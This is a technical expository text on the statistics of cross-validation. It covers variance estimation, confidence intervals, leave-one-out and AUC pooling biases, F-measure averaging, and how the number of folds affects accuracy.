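Bengio and Grandvalet measured the three terms in simulated linear regressions with 30 features. The between-fold term was large in small samples but faded as the sample grew, because the fitted models became nearly identical. But when they drew 5% of the observations from a distribution with 100 times the variance, the between-fold term was about as large as the first term, even with 20 training observations per coefficient.

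### Why one run cannot reveal its own variance

Bengio and Grandvalet proved that no estimator of the variance computed from the losses of a single cross-validation run is unbiased for every distribution. Estimating all three numbers from those losses and inserting them into the formula therefore can't give an unbiased estimate in every case.

1. A variance involves only squares and products of pairs of losses, so an estimator that is unbiased for every distribution can use nothing else.
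2. Let $\mu$ be the expected loss. A squared loss averages $v+\mu^2$, a product from the same fold averages $c_{\text{same}}+\mu^2$, and a product from different folds averages $c_{\text{diff}}+\mu^2$.
3. If the estimator gives these three kinds of product total weights $A$, $B$ and $C$, it averages $Av+Bc_{\text{same}}+Cc_{\text{diff}}+(A+B+C)\mu^2$.
4. To match the variance formula, the weights must be $A=1/n$, $B=(m-1)/n$ and $C=(n-m)/n$. To remove $\mu^2$, they must add up to 0. But these weights add up to 1.

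This difficulty does not arise when the losses are independent. Both covariances are then zero, so the analyst is free to choose $B$ and $C$ to cancel $\mu^2$, as the ordinary sample variance does.

Positive covariance between folds acts like a random amount added to all of a dataset's losses. Someone who sees only one dataset cannot tell whether the losses are high because the method is poor or because the dataset was unlucky. Splitting the data into new folds does not help, because the new losses come from the same dataset. The theorem also applies to cross-validated differences between two models.

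The result is narrower than its title may suggest. It does not rule out estimators with a small bias, estimators that work under extra assumptions, or procedures that fit additional models.

### When the usual interval is right

Two sets of theorems from 2020 give conditions under which confidence intervals become accurate in large samples. In *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, Bayle and colleagues proved a central limit theorem for the difference between the cross-validation estimate and $\bar R$, the average error of the fold models. Their standard error is almost identical to the usual one, so the theorem justifies the usual interval for $\bar R$, provided the fitting method is stable enough.

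We can calculate how much stability is enough. Let $d_i$ be the loss on observation $i$ minus the risk of the fold model that predicted it. The average of the $d_i$ is $\hat R_{\mathrm{CV}}-\bar R$.

1. Take two observations in the same fold. Once the training data are fixed, their $d$ values are independent and each averages zero, so their covariance is zero.
2. Take observations $i$ and $j$ in different folds. Each helped to train the model that predicted the other. Let $d_i^*$ be the value $d_i$ would have had if a fresh draw had replaced $j$ in the training data, and define $d_j^*$ in the same way.
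3. Then $\mathbb{E}[d_id_j]=\mathbb{E}[(d_i-d_i^*)(d_j-d_j^*)]$. The other three products in the expansion average zero, because each contains a $d$ value whose own test case has no influence on the other factor.
4. If replacing one training observation changes $d_i$ by $\delta$ in root-mean-square terms, the covariance is therefore at most $\delta^2$.

The variance of the average is thus within $\delta^2$ of the variance for independent losses, which is of order $1/n$. The usual formula works if $\delta$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$, as Bayle and colleagues' theorem requires. Many methods with a fixed number of parameters easily meet this condition, since one observation typically changes their predictions by an amount of order $1/n$.

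The usual cross-validation interval is too narrow for a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier trained on coin-flip labels. When observations are sorted by a single continuous predictor, about a third of the gaps between neighbours are smaller than the gaps on both sides, so about $n/3$ pairs of observations are each other's nearest neighbours. In leave-one-out cross-validation, the members of such a pair predict each other, and either both predictions are right or both are wrong. All other pairs of losses are uncorrelated. The variance of the estimate is therefore $5/(12n)$, whereas the usual formula gives $1/(4n)$. A nominal 90% interval covers the true error about 80% of the time, whether there are a thousand observations or a million. The choice of which error to estimate cannot explain the shortfall, because every model here has an error rate of exactly 50%.

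Even for stable methods, the theorem applies to the error of the fold models, each trained on only part of the data. When Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues tested these intervals, coverage of the fold models' error held steady as the sample grew. But coverage of the final model's error fell for methods that kept improving with more data, because the intervals narrowed around a value slightly above that error.

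Austern and Zhou's *Asymptotics of Cross-Validation* gives an interval for a learning method's average error over training sets of the size used in each fold. The interval must also allow for differences in model quality between datasets. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues describe its conditions as much stronger than those of Bayle and colleagues. To estimate the variance, the analyst cross-validates half the data, replaces one observation at a time with one from the other half, and records how much the estimate changes. The squared changes add up to the right total only if the effect of one observation barely depends on the others; otherwise the total is too large.

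This procedure needs about $n/2$ extra runs of cross-validation, which is roughly 1,260 model fits for 500 observations and five folds. In a regression with 20 features and 200 observations, Bates and colleagues found that the procedure's intervals were about twice as wide as those from their own method. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues traced part of this excess width, a factor of about 1.4, to a constant missing from the original formula.

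It is unclear how large a sample these theorems need. The 31% miss rate came from intervals nearly identical to those of Bayle and colleagues. Bates and colleagues suggest that 90 observations may be too few for the limiting result to apply, that the method may not be stable with so many features, or that the difference in targets matters.

### Nested cross-validation intervals

Bates and colleagues' alternative, called nested cross-validation, measures the error of cross-validation directly. It repeatedly hides a fold, cross-validates the rest, and checks the result against the hidden fold. Despite its name, it does not tune anything.

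1. Cut the data into $k$ folds at random and set one aside.
2. Run ordinary cross-validation on the other $k-1$ folds. Call the resulting estimate $a$.
3. Fit one model to all $k-1$ folds, and let $b$ be its average loss on the fold set aside.
4. Compute $(a-b)^2$. This is too large as a measure of the error in $a$, because $b$ is itself a noisy measurement of the model's risk.
5. Estimate the noise in $b$ by the variance of the losses in the set-aside fold divided by the number of cases in it, and subtract this from $(a-b)^2$.
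6. Repeat for every fold and for many random cuts, and average the results. This gives an estimate of the mean squared error of cross-validation.
7. Multiply by $(k-1)/k$ to allow for the larger full dataset, and take the square root. Use the result in place of the usual standard error. Centre the interval on the average of the $a$ values, less a correction for the smaller training sets.

The subtraction works because the fold set aside is fresh data. If $R$ is the risk of the model in step 3, then

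$$\mathbb{E}[(a-b)^2]=\mathbb{E}[(a-R)^2]+\mathbb{E}[(b-R)^2]$$

When the training folds are held fixed, $a$ and $R$ are constant and $b-R$ averages zero, so the cross term also averages zero. The estimate in step 6 is therefore unbiased for cross-validation with $k-1$ folds on the smaller sample, not for the original $k$-fold run. The impossibility theorem does not rule this out, because the method fits extra models and estimates a slightly different quantity.

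The drawback is that this method estimates a small number by subtracting one large, noisy number from another. With 100 observations, ten folds and an error rate of 20%, the noise in $b$ has a variance of $0.16/10=0.016$. If the average of $(a-b)^2$ is 0.0185, the difference is 0.0025, and its square root gives a typical error of 0.05. A 10% mistake in that average would change the difference by about three quarters. Bates and colleagues therefore used 200 random splits and kept the final standard error between the usual one and $\sqrt k$ times that value.

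The table shows how often nominal 90% intervals failed to contain the fitted model's error in the experiments. The first three rows are simulations, including a second run of the design with 90 observations. The last two use small samples from real data on crime rates and satellite images of crops.

| Data | Usual interval missed | Nested interval missed | Width of nested relative to usual |
|---|---|---|---|
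| 100 observations, 20 features, logistic regression | 18% | 8% | 1.23 |
| 90 observations, 1,000 features, sparse logistic regression | 28% | 13% | 1.53 |
| 100 observations, 500 features, sparse linear regression | 27% | 5% | 1.89 |
| Crime rates, 50 communities, 99 features | 24% | 14% | 2.82 |
| Crop type, 50 observations, 174 features | 14% | 8% | 1.21 |

The nested cross-validation intervals were better throughout, but with 50 communities they still missed the true error too often. They were also almost three times as wide as the standard intervals in that case. No theorem guarantees their coverage, so the evidence for them comes from experiments like these.

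Sun and Tibshirani (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for the Cox Model Test Error from Cross-Validation*, extended the method to survival analysis, where researchers predict which patients will die or relapse sooner. They scored models by the concordance index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model puts in the right order. This index is calculated for a set of patients and has no value for a single patient, so the noise in step 5 needed a different variance formula. In data from a colon cancer trial, the usual 90% intervals missed the true value in 17% of runs and the nested ones in 10%. With 150 patients and 180 gene-expression measurements, the usual intervals missed in 21% of runs and the nested ones in 11%.

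### The cost, and a shortcut

Each random split into $k$ folds requires fitting $k$ models that leave out one fold and $k(k-1)/2$ that leave out two. With ten folds and 200 splits, that makes 11,000 fits, compared with ten for ordinary cross-validation. The sparse logistic regression took Bates and colleagues about ten seconds on a personal computer, but a model that takes an hour to train would need more than a year of computing.

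For some models a single fit is enough. Cao and Stringer (2026), in *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression*, extended the leverage shortcut for leave-one-out to nested intervals. Their method applies when the predictions are a fixed matrix $H$ times the responses, as in ridge regression and spline smoothing, and when the loss is squared error. If $J$ is a set of observations, the errors that the model would have made on them had it never seen them are

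$$(I-H_{JJ})^{-1}(y_J-\hat y_J)$$

Here $y_J-\hat y_J$ are the ordinary residuals, $H_{JJ}$ is the part of $H$ that relates the observations in $J$ to one another, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Applying the formula to every fold and every pair of folds gives all the losses that the nested method needs. With five folds and 200 cuts, the formula replaces 3,000 fits.

When the number of folds grows with the sample, the shortcut reduces the computation by a factor of order $n$. But its matrix calculations also take time, and with a small, fixed number of folds and a large sample, refitting can be faster. Cao and Stringer give a formula for the number of folds at which the shortcut becomes faster. The shortcut does not help with random forests, neural networks or classification error, where refitting often takes the most computation.

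### Which intervals did best in a neutral comparison

Most evidence for each method comes from the people who proposed it. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues compared 13 methods, none of which they had proposed, using seven learning algorithms on 19 datasets, 18 of them simulated. For each combination, they usually drew 500 samples of 100 to 10,000 observations, computed nominal 95% intervals, and measured the true error on 100,000 further observations.

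They first discarded methods whose coverage averaged more than ten percentage points too low, or whose intervals were typically more than about twice the ideal width. Further checks left five candidates, including the usual interval, which was too narrow on average and failed with decision trees, more badly as the number of folds increased. A single split with 90% of the data for training gave fairly reliable but much wider intervals. Nested cross-validation and two methods that Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio published in 2003 did best.

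Nadeau and Bengio's corrected resampled-t interval uses $K$ random splits into training and test sets of sizes $n_1$ and $n_2$. If the $K$ test errors were independent, the variance of their average would be their sample variance divided by $K$. An analyst could then make the interval as narrow as desired by adding splits, without collecting any data. The correction replaces the factor $1/K$ with

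$$\frac1K+\frac{n_2}{n_1}$$

With 25 splits and 90% of the data used for training, adding the ratio of test to training data raises the variance factor from 0.04 to 0.151, which nearly doubles the width of the error bar. The added term does not shrink as the number of splits increases. It is a rule of thumb rather than a derived result.

The conservative-Z method repeatedly splits the data in half, estimates the error separately in each half, and estimates the variance from the squared difference between the two results. The halves share no observations, which avoids the problem of overlap. The intervals tend to be too wide because an estimate from half the data is noisier than one from all of it.

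| Sample size | Recommended interval | Model fits |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 100 | Nested, 5 folds, at least 25 random cuts | 375 or more |
| Up to about 100 | Conservative-Z, 25 pairs of halves, at least 10 splits each | 510 or more |
| Larger | Corrected resampled-t, at least 25 splits, 90% for training | 25 or more |
| Larger | Conservative-Z, 10 pairs of halves, 5 splits each | 105 |

On larger datasets, conservative-Z had slightly more accurate coverage than corrected resampled-t but wider intervals. Nested intervals did notably worse with tuned neural networks. But Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues had reduced the number of random splits to three to save time, and almost every standard error for the networks came from the method's built-in limits rather than from the estimate itself. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the method performs when run in full.

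The rankings also leave out three datasets on which every method performed very poorly with the standard losses. These had extreme outliers, heavy-tailed responses or highly correlated features. A loss that limits the influence of large errors improved coverage considerably on these datasets. The study covered only i.i.d. tabular data and included little tuning, so it offers limited guidance for models with elaborate training procedures.

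### Small samples

An error bar corrected for correlation between folds will still be wide if the sample is small. If a classifier is right 80% of the time, its accuracy on 100 independent test cases has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8\times0.2/100}=0.04$, so the 95% interval is about ±8 percentage points. With 30 cases it is ±14 points, and with 1,000 cases ±2.5. Narrowing it to ±2 points takes about 1,500 cases. These figures assume no correlation between folds. If correlation widened the interval by a factor of 1.6, as in the simulation with 1,000 features, 100 cases would give about ±12.5 points.

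Brain-imaging studies often have small samples. In *Cross-validation failure* (2018), Gaël Varoquaux estimated their error bars at about ±10 percentage points for 100 samples, and warned that the standard error across folds greatly understates them. With error bars that wide, a reported accuracy of 60% on a balanced two-class problem is barely distinguishable from guessing.

Adding folds improves precision only up to a limit when the folds' errors are positively correlated. If the errors of $k$ folds have a pairwise correlation of $\rho$, their average is only as precise as that of $k/(1+(k-1)\rho)$ independent folds with the same variance. For $\rho=0.2$, ten folds give the precision of about 3.6 independent ones, and no number of folds gives the precision of more than five. Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, makes this point using an effective number of folds, and proposes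 that researchers with small samples report an upper bound on the risk instead of the accuracy alone.

The simplest such bound, due to Wassily Hoeffding, applies to $n$ independent test losses between 0 and 1. With 95% confidence, the true error is at most the observed error plus $\sqrt{\ln(20)/(2n)}$. For 100 cases this adds 12 percentage points, so an observed error of 20% gives an upper limit of about 32%. A normal approximation would put the limit at 27%, but Hoeffding's bound holds at any sample size. Cross-validation losses need a further allowance because they are not independent.

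Gorriz also found that splitting small samples with several subgroups can make the fold models erratic, because some training sets may contain few or no members of a rare subgroup. In simulations with linear classifiers and few features, bounds based on training error plus a correction for optimism could be tighter than those based on k-fold cross-validation while still holding as often as required. This advantage disappeared once the sample was large enough.

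## Does it matter how many folds there are and how they are cut?

In small samples, how an analyst splits the data can produce an absurd result. For example, a sample might contain five cases from class A and five from class B, drawn from a population in which the classes are equally common. The model ignores the predictors and assigns every new case to whichever class is more common in its training data. Either choice is wrong for half of future cases, so the true error rate is 50%. Leave-one-out cross-validation goes as follows.

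1. Remove a case from class A. The training data now contain four cases from A and five from B.
2. The majority class is B, so the model predicts B for the removed case, which is wrong.
3. Put the case back and remove one from class B. Now A has the majority, and the model predicts A, which is wrong again.
4. The same happens for all ten cases, so the estimated error rate is 100%.

Kohavi (1995), in *A Study of Cross-Validation and Bootstrap for Accuracy Estimation and Model Selection*, described this failure using a dataset of 150 irises, 50 from each of three species. The majority rule should be right a third of the time, but leave-one-out estimates its accuracy at 0%. Every fold gives the same result, so the standard deviation across folds is also zero, which wrongly suggests a very precise estimate. Holding out a random third of the flowers causes a milder version of the problem, with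 an average estimated accuracy of about 28%.

None of this contradicts the proof that cross-validation is right on average. If the ten labels are fair coin flips, the possible results are:

| Split of the ten labels | Probability | Leave-one-out error |
|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | 24.6% | 100% |
| 6–4 | 41.0% | 40% |
| 7–3 | 23.4% | 30% |
| 8–2 | 8.8% | 20% |
| 9–1 | 2.0% | 10% |
| 10–0 | 0.2% | 0% |

The estimate averages exactly 50% across datasets, although it is never 50% for any single dataset. It is typically off by 29 percentage points, compared with 16 for a test on ten new cases.

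### How removing a case shifts the training average

The majority rule is an extreme case of a more general effect. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, point out that removing any case moves the average label of the remaining data in the opposite direction. If $\bar y$ is the average of all $n$ labels, the average without case $i$ is

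$$\bar y_{-i}=\frac{n\bar y-y_i}{n-1}$$

With five 0s and five 1s, this is 4/9 when the removed label is 1 and 5/9 when it is 0. Anyone who knows the training average can therefore work out the hidden label. Austin and colleagues built a rule that ignores the features and gives each case a score equal to minus the training average. Under leave-one-out, every positive case scores higher than every negative one, so the rule has an AUC of 1.0 on any dataset that contains both classes. (The AUC is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one.)

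Real models usually err in the other direction. When the features contain little information, a model tends to predict something close to the average training label. That average is slightly lower when the held-out case is positive. Austin and colleagues simulated datasets with random labels and 20 random features, so a fair evaluation would give an AUC of 0.5. Under leave-one-out, logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients had a mean AUC of 0.23. Random forests and a five-nearest-neighbour classifier both averaged 0.48, because their predictions depended less on the overall average. With the strongest penalties, which make logistic regression predict almost exactly the training average, the AUC was 0.

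These errors, unlike those in the table above, do not cancel out across datasets. The unbiasedness proof covers losses that each involve one test case and one model. An AUC compares the scores of two cases, and under leave-one-out those scores come from two different models.

Larger test sets weaken the effect. Austin and colleagues tested the rule that scores each case as minus the training average on datasets of 250 to 300 cases. When they left out four cases at a time, its AUC was 0.76 with balanced classes and 0.88 when only 10% of cases were positive. With 100 cases left out, its AUC was still 0.55.

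### Rebalancing and stratification

Austin and colleagues propose removing one more training case, chosen at random from the opposite class to the held-out case. In the ten-case example, every training set then has four cases from each class, so the training average no longer varies. If the majority rule always chooses A in a tie, its estimated error is 50%, which is correct. With this correction, penalised logistic regression on random data had an AUC of about 0.5.

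They also compared the two procedures on 49 public datasets, each cut down to 50 cases. The median AUC of penalised logistic regression was 0.74 with ordinary leave-one-out and 0.81 with rebalancing. The procedures differed most on datasets that were hard to predict. On several of them ordinary leave-one-out gave an AUC of 0, while no rebalanced result fell below 0.4.

The differences were much smaller when Austin and colleagues repeated published medical analyses:

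| Prediction task | Leave-one-out AUC | Rebalanced AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Preterm birth | 0.692 | 0.697 |
| Complications of cancer immunotherapy | 0.817 | 0.833 |
| Chronic fatigue syndrome, gradient boosting | 0.818 | 0.824 |
| Chronic fatigue syndrome, XGBoost | 0.796 | 0.817 |

Models with a useful signal are less likely to fall back on the training average, so the bias is unlikely to overturn a strong published result. It can still mislead an analyst who is tuning a model. In the immunotherapy data, a weak penalty scored best under ordinary leave-one-out, but a much stronger one scored best after rebalancing, with an AUC of 0.845. Ordinary leave-one-out could give an AUC of 0 for penalties in that stronger range.

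A more familiar remedy is stratification, which gives every fold the same proportion of each class. It removes the bias completely if the proportions match exactly. With five cases per fold, an exact match is possible when 20% of cases are positive, since each fold can hold one positive and four negatives. When 10% are positive, some folds have one positive and others have none. In Austin and colleagues' simulations with random labels, stratified five-case folds gave an average AUC of 0.50 when 20% of cases were positive and less than 0.45 when 10% were. Leave-one-out cannot be stratified. An analyst also cannot balance every label at once when each case has many labels, such as the topics of a news article.

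Adjusting the predictions afterwards is riskier. Rescaling each prediction using the model's predictions on its own training set removes the shift for logistic regression, but it fails for a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts only 0 or 1. Among cases predicted as 0, rescaling gives slightly higher scores to those with a lower training average, which are exactly the positive cases. Austin and colleagues found that, on random labels, this pushed the AUC above 0.5, and above 0.8 when one class was very rare.

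For numerical responses, removing a single observation rarely makes the training average exactly equal to the overall average. Austin and colleagues therefore remove the observation that brings the training average closest to the overall average without passing it. This hardly changed the results on real regression datasets, where the median $R^2$ was 0.44 with or without the removal.

### Pooling scores across folds

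The same problem affects k-fold cross-validation whenever an analyst pools the scores from all the folds and computes a single AUC. Suppose the model from one fold gives its positive test case a score of 0.9 and its negative case 0.6, while the model from another fold gives its positive case 0.4 and its negative case 0.1. Each model ranks its own cases perfectly, but in the pooled list the second model's positive case falls below the first model's negative case, so the AUC is only 0.75.

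Forman and Scholz (2010), in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, found a real example while classifying news articles. In four-fold cross-validation, a linear classifier had AUCs of 96%, 91%, 94% and 87%, which average 92%. Pooling the scores before computing the AUC gave 80%, because the four models' scores were scaled differently. Forman and Scholz allow that pooling makes sense for someone who wants to penalise such inconsistency. Most people who report an AUC care only about ranking, which the average measures within each fold, while the pooled AUC also depends on how consistently the models' scores are scaled. At the time, the widely used program WEKA pooled the scores in one of its interfaces and averaged the AUCs in another.

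Averaging within folds removes the bias from pooling, but in small datasets the estimates vary a lot, and as *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) notes, a fold without positive cases has no AUC. *An experimental comparison of cross-validation techniques* (Airola and colleagues, 2011) recommends leave-pair-out cross-validation. The analyst holds out one positive and one negative case, fits the model to the rest, checks whether it ranks the pair correctly, and repeats this for every positive-negative pair. The same model scores both cases in a pair, and every training set has the same class balance. In the paper's simulations, the estimates from this method were almost unbiased and varied as little as those from the best alternative.

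Leave-pair-out cross-validation fits a separate model for every pair of one positive and one negative case, so 50 cases of each class require 2,500 models. Stratified ten-fold cross-validation needs only ten models, but it compares only cases in the same fold, which covers 250 of the pairs. O'Connell and Speiser (2026) show in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* that this incomplete coverage adds noise that grows with the number of folds and is worse for rare outcomes. In their simulations, the averaged AUC varied less with five folds than with ten. They recommend a compromise that Waleed Yousef published in 2019, which divides each class into ten folds and holds out every combination of one positive and one negative fold. This covers all 2,500 pairs with 100 fits.

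### Averaging F-measures when positives are rare

Accuracy is the same whether an analyst averages it over equal folds or counts all the correct predictions at the end. The F-measure, a common score for rare classes, is not. It combines precision, the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, with recall, the share of positive cases that the model flags. With $TP$ true positives, $FP$ false positives and $FN$ missed positives,

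$$F=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Forman and Scholz give the results of a four-fold run on 1,504 documents, of which 15 were positive:

| Fold | Positives | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision | Recall | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 80% | 100% | 89% |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 24% | 100% | 38% |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 38% | 75% | 50% |

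Averaging the $F$ values in the last column gives 69%. Averaging precision and recall over the folds and then combining them into $F$ gives 73%. Adding up the counts over the folds and computing $F$ once gives 58%. Published papers have used all three methods, usually without specifying which.

Forman and Scholz compared ways of calculating the F-measure from ten-fold cross-validation by simulating the procedure a million times for a classifier with a known F-measure. Only calculating $F$ from the counts totalled over all folds gave an almost unbiased estimate. The other methods do badly because $F$ is a nonlinear function of the counts, and when a fold has only one or two positives, missing one can change its $F$ drastically.

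A further problem is that precision is undefined (0/0) in a fold where the classifier flags nothing. In another of their examples, the F-measure was 77% when calculated from the total counts across folds. Averaging the folds' F-measures gave 67% if the undefined one was set to zero and 89% if it was skipped. Setting it to zero also favours classifiers that raise more false alarms, since they are less likely to flag nothing in a fold.

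### Early experiments on the number of folds

The usual advice to use ten folds draws heavily on experiments from the 1990s. Kohavi ran a decision-tree program and a naive Bayes classifier (a simple probability model) more than half a million times on samples from real datasets, and compared the estimates with accuracy on the remaining data. Two folds gave estimates that were too pessimistic and highly variable. With decision trees, leave-one-out was also highly variable on three of the seven datasets. Stratification reduced the bias and slightly reduced the variance. On one dataset with many classes, it raised the two-fold accuracy estimate, which had been too low, by seven percentage points. Kohavi recommended stratified ten-fold cross-validation for choosing models, even when there is enough computing power for more folds. Martin and Hirschberg (1996) also favoured cross-validation with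 ten or more folds after running their own simulations.

Kohavi's analysis showed that if removing a fold never changes the model's predictions, the cross-validation estimate has the same variance as $n$ independent tests, whatever the number of folds. This differs from a common explanation for the variability of leave-one-out, which is that its training sets are almost identical and so its errors are highly correlated. The variance depends on how the model responds when cases are removed, and recent theory has reached opposite conclusions for different kinds of response.

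### A lower bound that grows with the number of folds

Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2026), in *Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority*, calculated exactly how the number of folds affects the majority rule when the labels are fair coin flips. Every model then has a risk of 1/2, so smaller training sets cause no bias and the only error is random. The mean squared error of k-fold cross-validation is

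$$\frac{1}{4n}+\frac{k-1}{k}\,C,\qquad C=\frac14\sum_{i=0}^{m-1} b_{m-1}(i)^2\;b_{n-2m}(h-i)$$

Here $m=n/k$ is the size of a fold, $h$ is $(n-m)/2$ rounded down, and $b_r(i)$ is the probability of getting $i$ heads in $r$ tosses of a fair coin. $C$ is the covariance between the error rates of two folds, and its size follows from a rough argument. The term $1/(4n)$ is the error of a test on $n$ fresh cases.

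1. The surplus of one label over the other is typically of order $\sqrt m$ in a fold and $\sqrt n$ in the whole dataset. A fold can therefore tip the majority only in near-ties, which have a probability of order $\sqrt{m/n}=1/\sqrt k$.
2. In a near-tie, a fold with a surplus of 1s pushes the model tested on another fold towards predicting 1. If both folds have a surplus of 1s, both models do well. If their surpluses are opposite, both do badly. The error rates therefore rise and fall together.
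3. Each error rate differs from 1/2 by about $1/\sqrt m$, so in near-ties the covariance is of order $1/m=k/n$.
4. Multiplying by the probability of a near-tie gives a covariance of order $\sqrt k/n$.

For 100 cases, the exact formula gives these typical errors, in percentage points:

| Folds | Typical error of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 7.8 |
| 100 (leave-one-out) | 15.0 |

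The training error and a test on 100 fresh cases would each typically miss the true error rate by 5.0 points. With 10,000 cases, leave-one-out still misses by about 4.5 points, while a test on 10,000 fresh cases would miss by 0.5.

Nachum and colleagues extend the result to any classification method that picks the rule with the lowest training error from a set of two or more. Two of the rules must give different predictions for some predictor value. If every case in the population has that value and a coin flip decides which prediction is right, the method follows the majority of the labels. So for every such method and every $k$, there is a population in which the mean squared error of the cross-validation estimate is at least a constant times $\sqrt k/n$. Even with two folds, the best choice for large samples of this kind, the mean squared error is $1+2/\pi\approx1.64$ times that of an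 estimate from $n$ fresh cases.

The result also shows a weakness in arguments from stability. For this rule, two folds are much better than leave-one-out. Bounds based on how much the predictions change imply that two folds should be worse, because removing half the data changes the majority far more often than removing one case.

Using more folds can also make the error estimate much more accurate. In their earlier paper, Nachum and colleagues analysed a method that learns a linear function in arithmetic modulo a prime number. Suppose the prime is 101 and the function has 95 unknown coefficients. With 100 noiseless examples, the final model is almost certain to be exactly right. Ten-fold cross-validation trains on only 90 examples, which are too few to determine the coefficients, so the fold models are almost certainly wrong, and any wrong linear function errs on about 99% of cases. Ten-fold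 cross-validation therefore gives an error rate of about 99% for a perfect model, while leave-one-out correctly gives about 0%.

They also constructed a rule for which averaging over folds has limited benefit. It predicts the same class for every case and switches class each time the number of 1s in the training data passes another multiple of $\sqrt m$. On coin-flip labels, the covariance between folds is about $0.042/m$ and the variance of one fold is $0.25/m$, so averaging can reduce the variance only about sixfold, however many folds there are. The rule is impractical, but it shows that k-fold cross-validation is not guaranteed to use the data much more efficiently than a single held-out fold.

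### A variance that barely depends on the number of folds

O'Connell and Speiser reach a more favourable conclusion about leave-one-out. They start from the fact that each observation affects the estimate in two ways, once as a test case and again through the models it helps to train. In k-fold cross-validation every observation has the same weight in each role. To a first approximation, the variance of the estimate is

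$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat R_{\mathrm{CV}})\approx\frac{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_T^2+2\gamma}{n}$$

- $\sigma_V^2$ measures how much the expected loss varies from one test case to another.
- $\sigma_T^2$ measures how much individual training observations differ in their effect on the model's risk.
- $\gamma$ is the covariance between an observation's two effects.

The number of folds does not appear in the formula. Using more folds makes the training sets overlap more, but the covariances between losses still contribute $(\sigma_T^2+2\gamma)/n$ in total. O'Connell and Speiser therefore call the usual argument about overlapping training sets misleading.

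The number of folds affects only smaller terms of the variance, of order $1/n^2$. One of these comes from the random assignment of observations to folds, which leave-one-out avoids. O'Connell and Speiser conclude that leave-one-out has the smallest variance of any k-fold scheme, up to still smaller terms, under the following conditions.

- The observations are i.i.d., and the fitting method ignores their order.
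- Joint effects, meaning those that depend on combinations of observations rather than on each one separately, contribute variance of a smaller order than $1/n$. The remaining pairwise effects must also settle down as the sample grows.
- The part of the variance that comes from drawing the dataset does not increase with the size of the training sets.

They tested the theory on a method that predicts by averaging nearby responses with fixed weights. Across 100,000 simulated datasets for each setting, the measured variance ranged from 0.8% below the predicted value to 6% above it. With 250 observations, the variance of the estimated squared error fell steadily as the number of folds increased from two to five to ten, and was lowest for leave-one-out. This method meets the theory's conditions, so the simulation confirms the calculations but doesn't establish how many popular methods behave this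 way. Kohavi's results for decision trees suggest that some do not.

### Why the two results differ

The majority rule on coin-flip labels violates the condition on joint effects. Its expected loss, averaged over training sets, is 1/2 whichever label a case has, so $\sigma_V^2$ is zero (or nearly zero, if ties are possible). Every model has a risk of 1/2, so $\sigma_T^2$ and $\gamma$ are also zero. The approximate formula gives a variance of about zero, but the true variance is at least $1/(4n)$. The true variance comes entirely from how each label combines with the others to decide the majority.

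The problem disappears when the labels are less evenly balanced. If 60% of the population has label 1, a sample of 1,000 almost never comes close to a tie, so the majority rule almost always predicts 1. Cross-validation then typically misses the true error rate by 1.5 percentage points, whatever the number of folds. With fair coin flips, leave-one-out typically misses by 8.1 points at the same sample size. For the same fitting method, using few folds can therefore give a more accurate estimate in one population and make no difference in another.

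Nachum and colleagues' bound concerns the worst population for each method, which may not resemble real data. It also applies only to methods that minimise the number of training errors, which excludes logistic regression and most other methods that minimise a smooth loss. For a fixed number of folds, such as five or ten, $\sqrt k$ is a constant. The bound is a serious warning about using leave-one-out with classifiers that can switch abruptly, but it doesn't show that two folds are generally best.

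The two papers also measure the error of the cross-validation estimate differently. O'Connell and Speiser study its variance around the method's average error at the reduced training size. Nachum and colleagues study its squared distance from the error of the fitted model, which includes any bias from training on less data. The two measures agree for the majority rule on coin flips, since every model has the same risk. They differ greatly for the linear functions modulo 101, where the ten-fold estimate has a tiny variance across datasets but is about 99 percentage points too high.

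### What repeating cross-validation can fix

Two analysts who run ten-fold cross-validation on the same data usually get different answers because they shuffle the observations differently. Many therefore repeat the procedure with new random folds and average the results. O'Connell and Speiser show that, for $R$ repetitions and a loss that applies to single observations,

$$\operatorname{Var}=\text{sampling variance}+\frac{\text{split noise}}{R}$$

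Repeating cross-validation with new random folds reduces only the noise from the random split. It does not reduce the sampling variance, which comes from having drawn this dataset rather than another.

The ten cases with five of each class make the limit visible. Leave-one-out involves no random choice, so repeating it gives 100% every time. With two folds of five, the estimated error depends on the shuffle:

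| Labels in the two folds | Probability | Two-fold error |
|---|---|---|
| 3–2 and 2–3 | 79.4% | 60% |
| 4–1 and 1–4 | 19.8% | 80% |
| 5–0 and 0–5 | 0.8% | 100% |

Averaging over many shuffles brings the estimate to 64%, and no amount of repetition will bring it to the true 50%.

Split noise is often small. For a model that predicts the average of its training responses, with 100 normally distributed observations and squared-error loss, O'Connell and Speiser's formulas give split noise of about 8% of the total variance with two folds and 0.5% with ten. Repeating ten-fold cross-validation in this case would make the result easier to reproduce but hardly any more accurate. Repetition helps more when the fitted model is unstable, because split noise can then be as large as the rest of the variance.

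Independent random splits are less efficient than folds because they test some observations more often than others. With ten random splits that each hold out 10% of the data, about 35% of the observations are never tested. If $\sigma_T^2$ and $\gamma$ are negligible, the variance is about 90% higher than for one run of ten-fold cross-validation, which requires the same number of fits. With 100 random splits, the variance is still 9% higher than for that single run.

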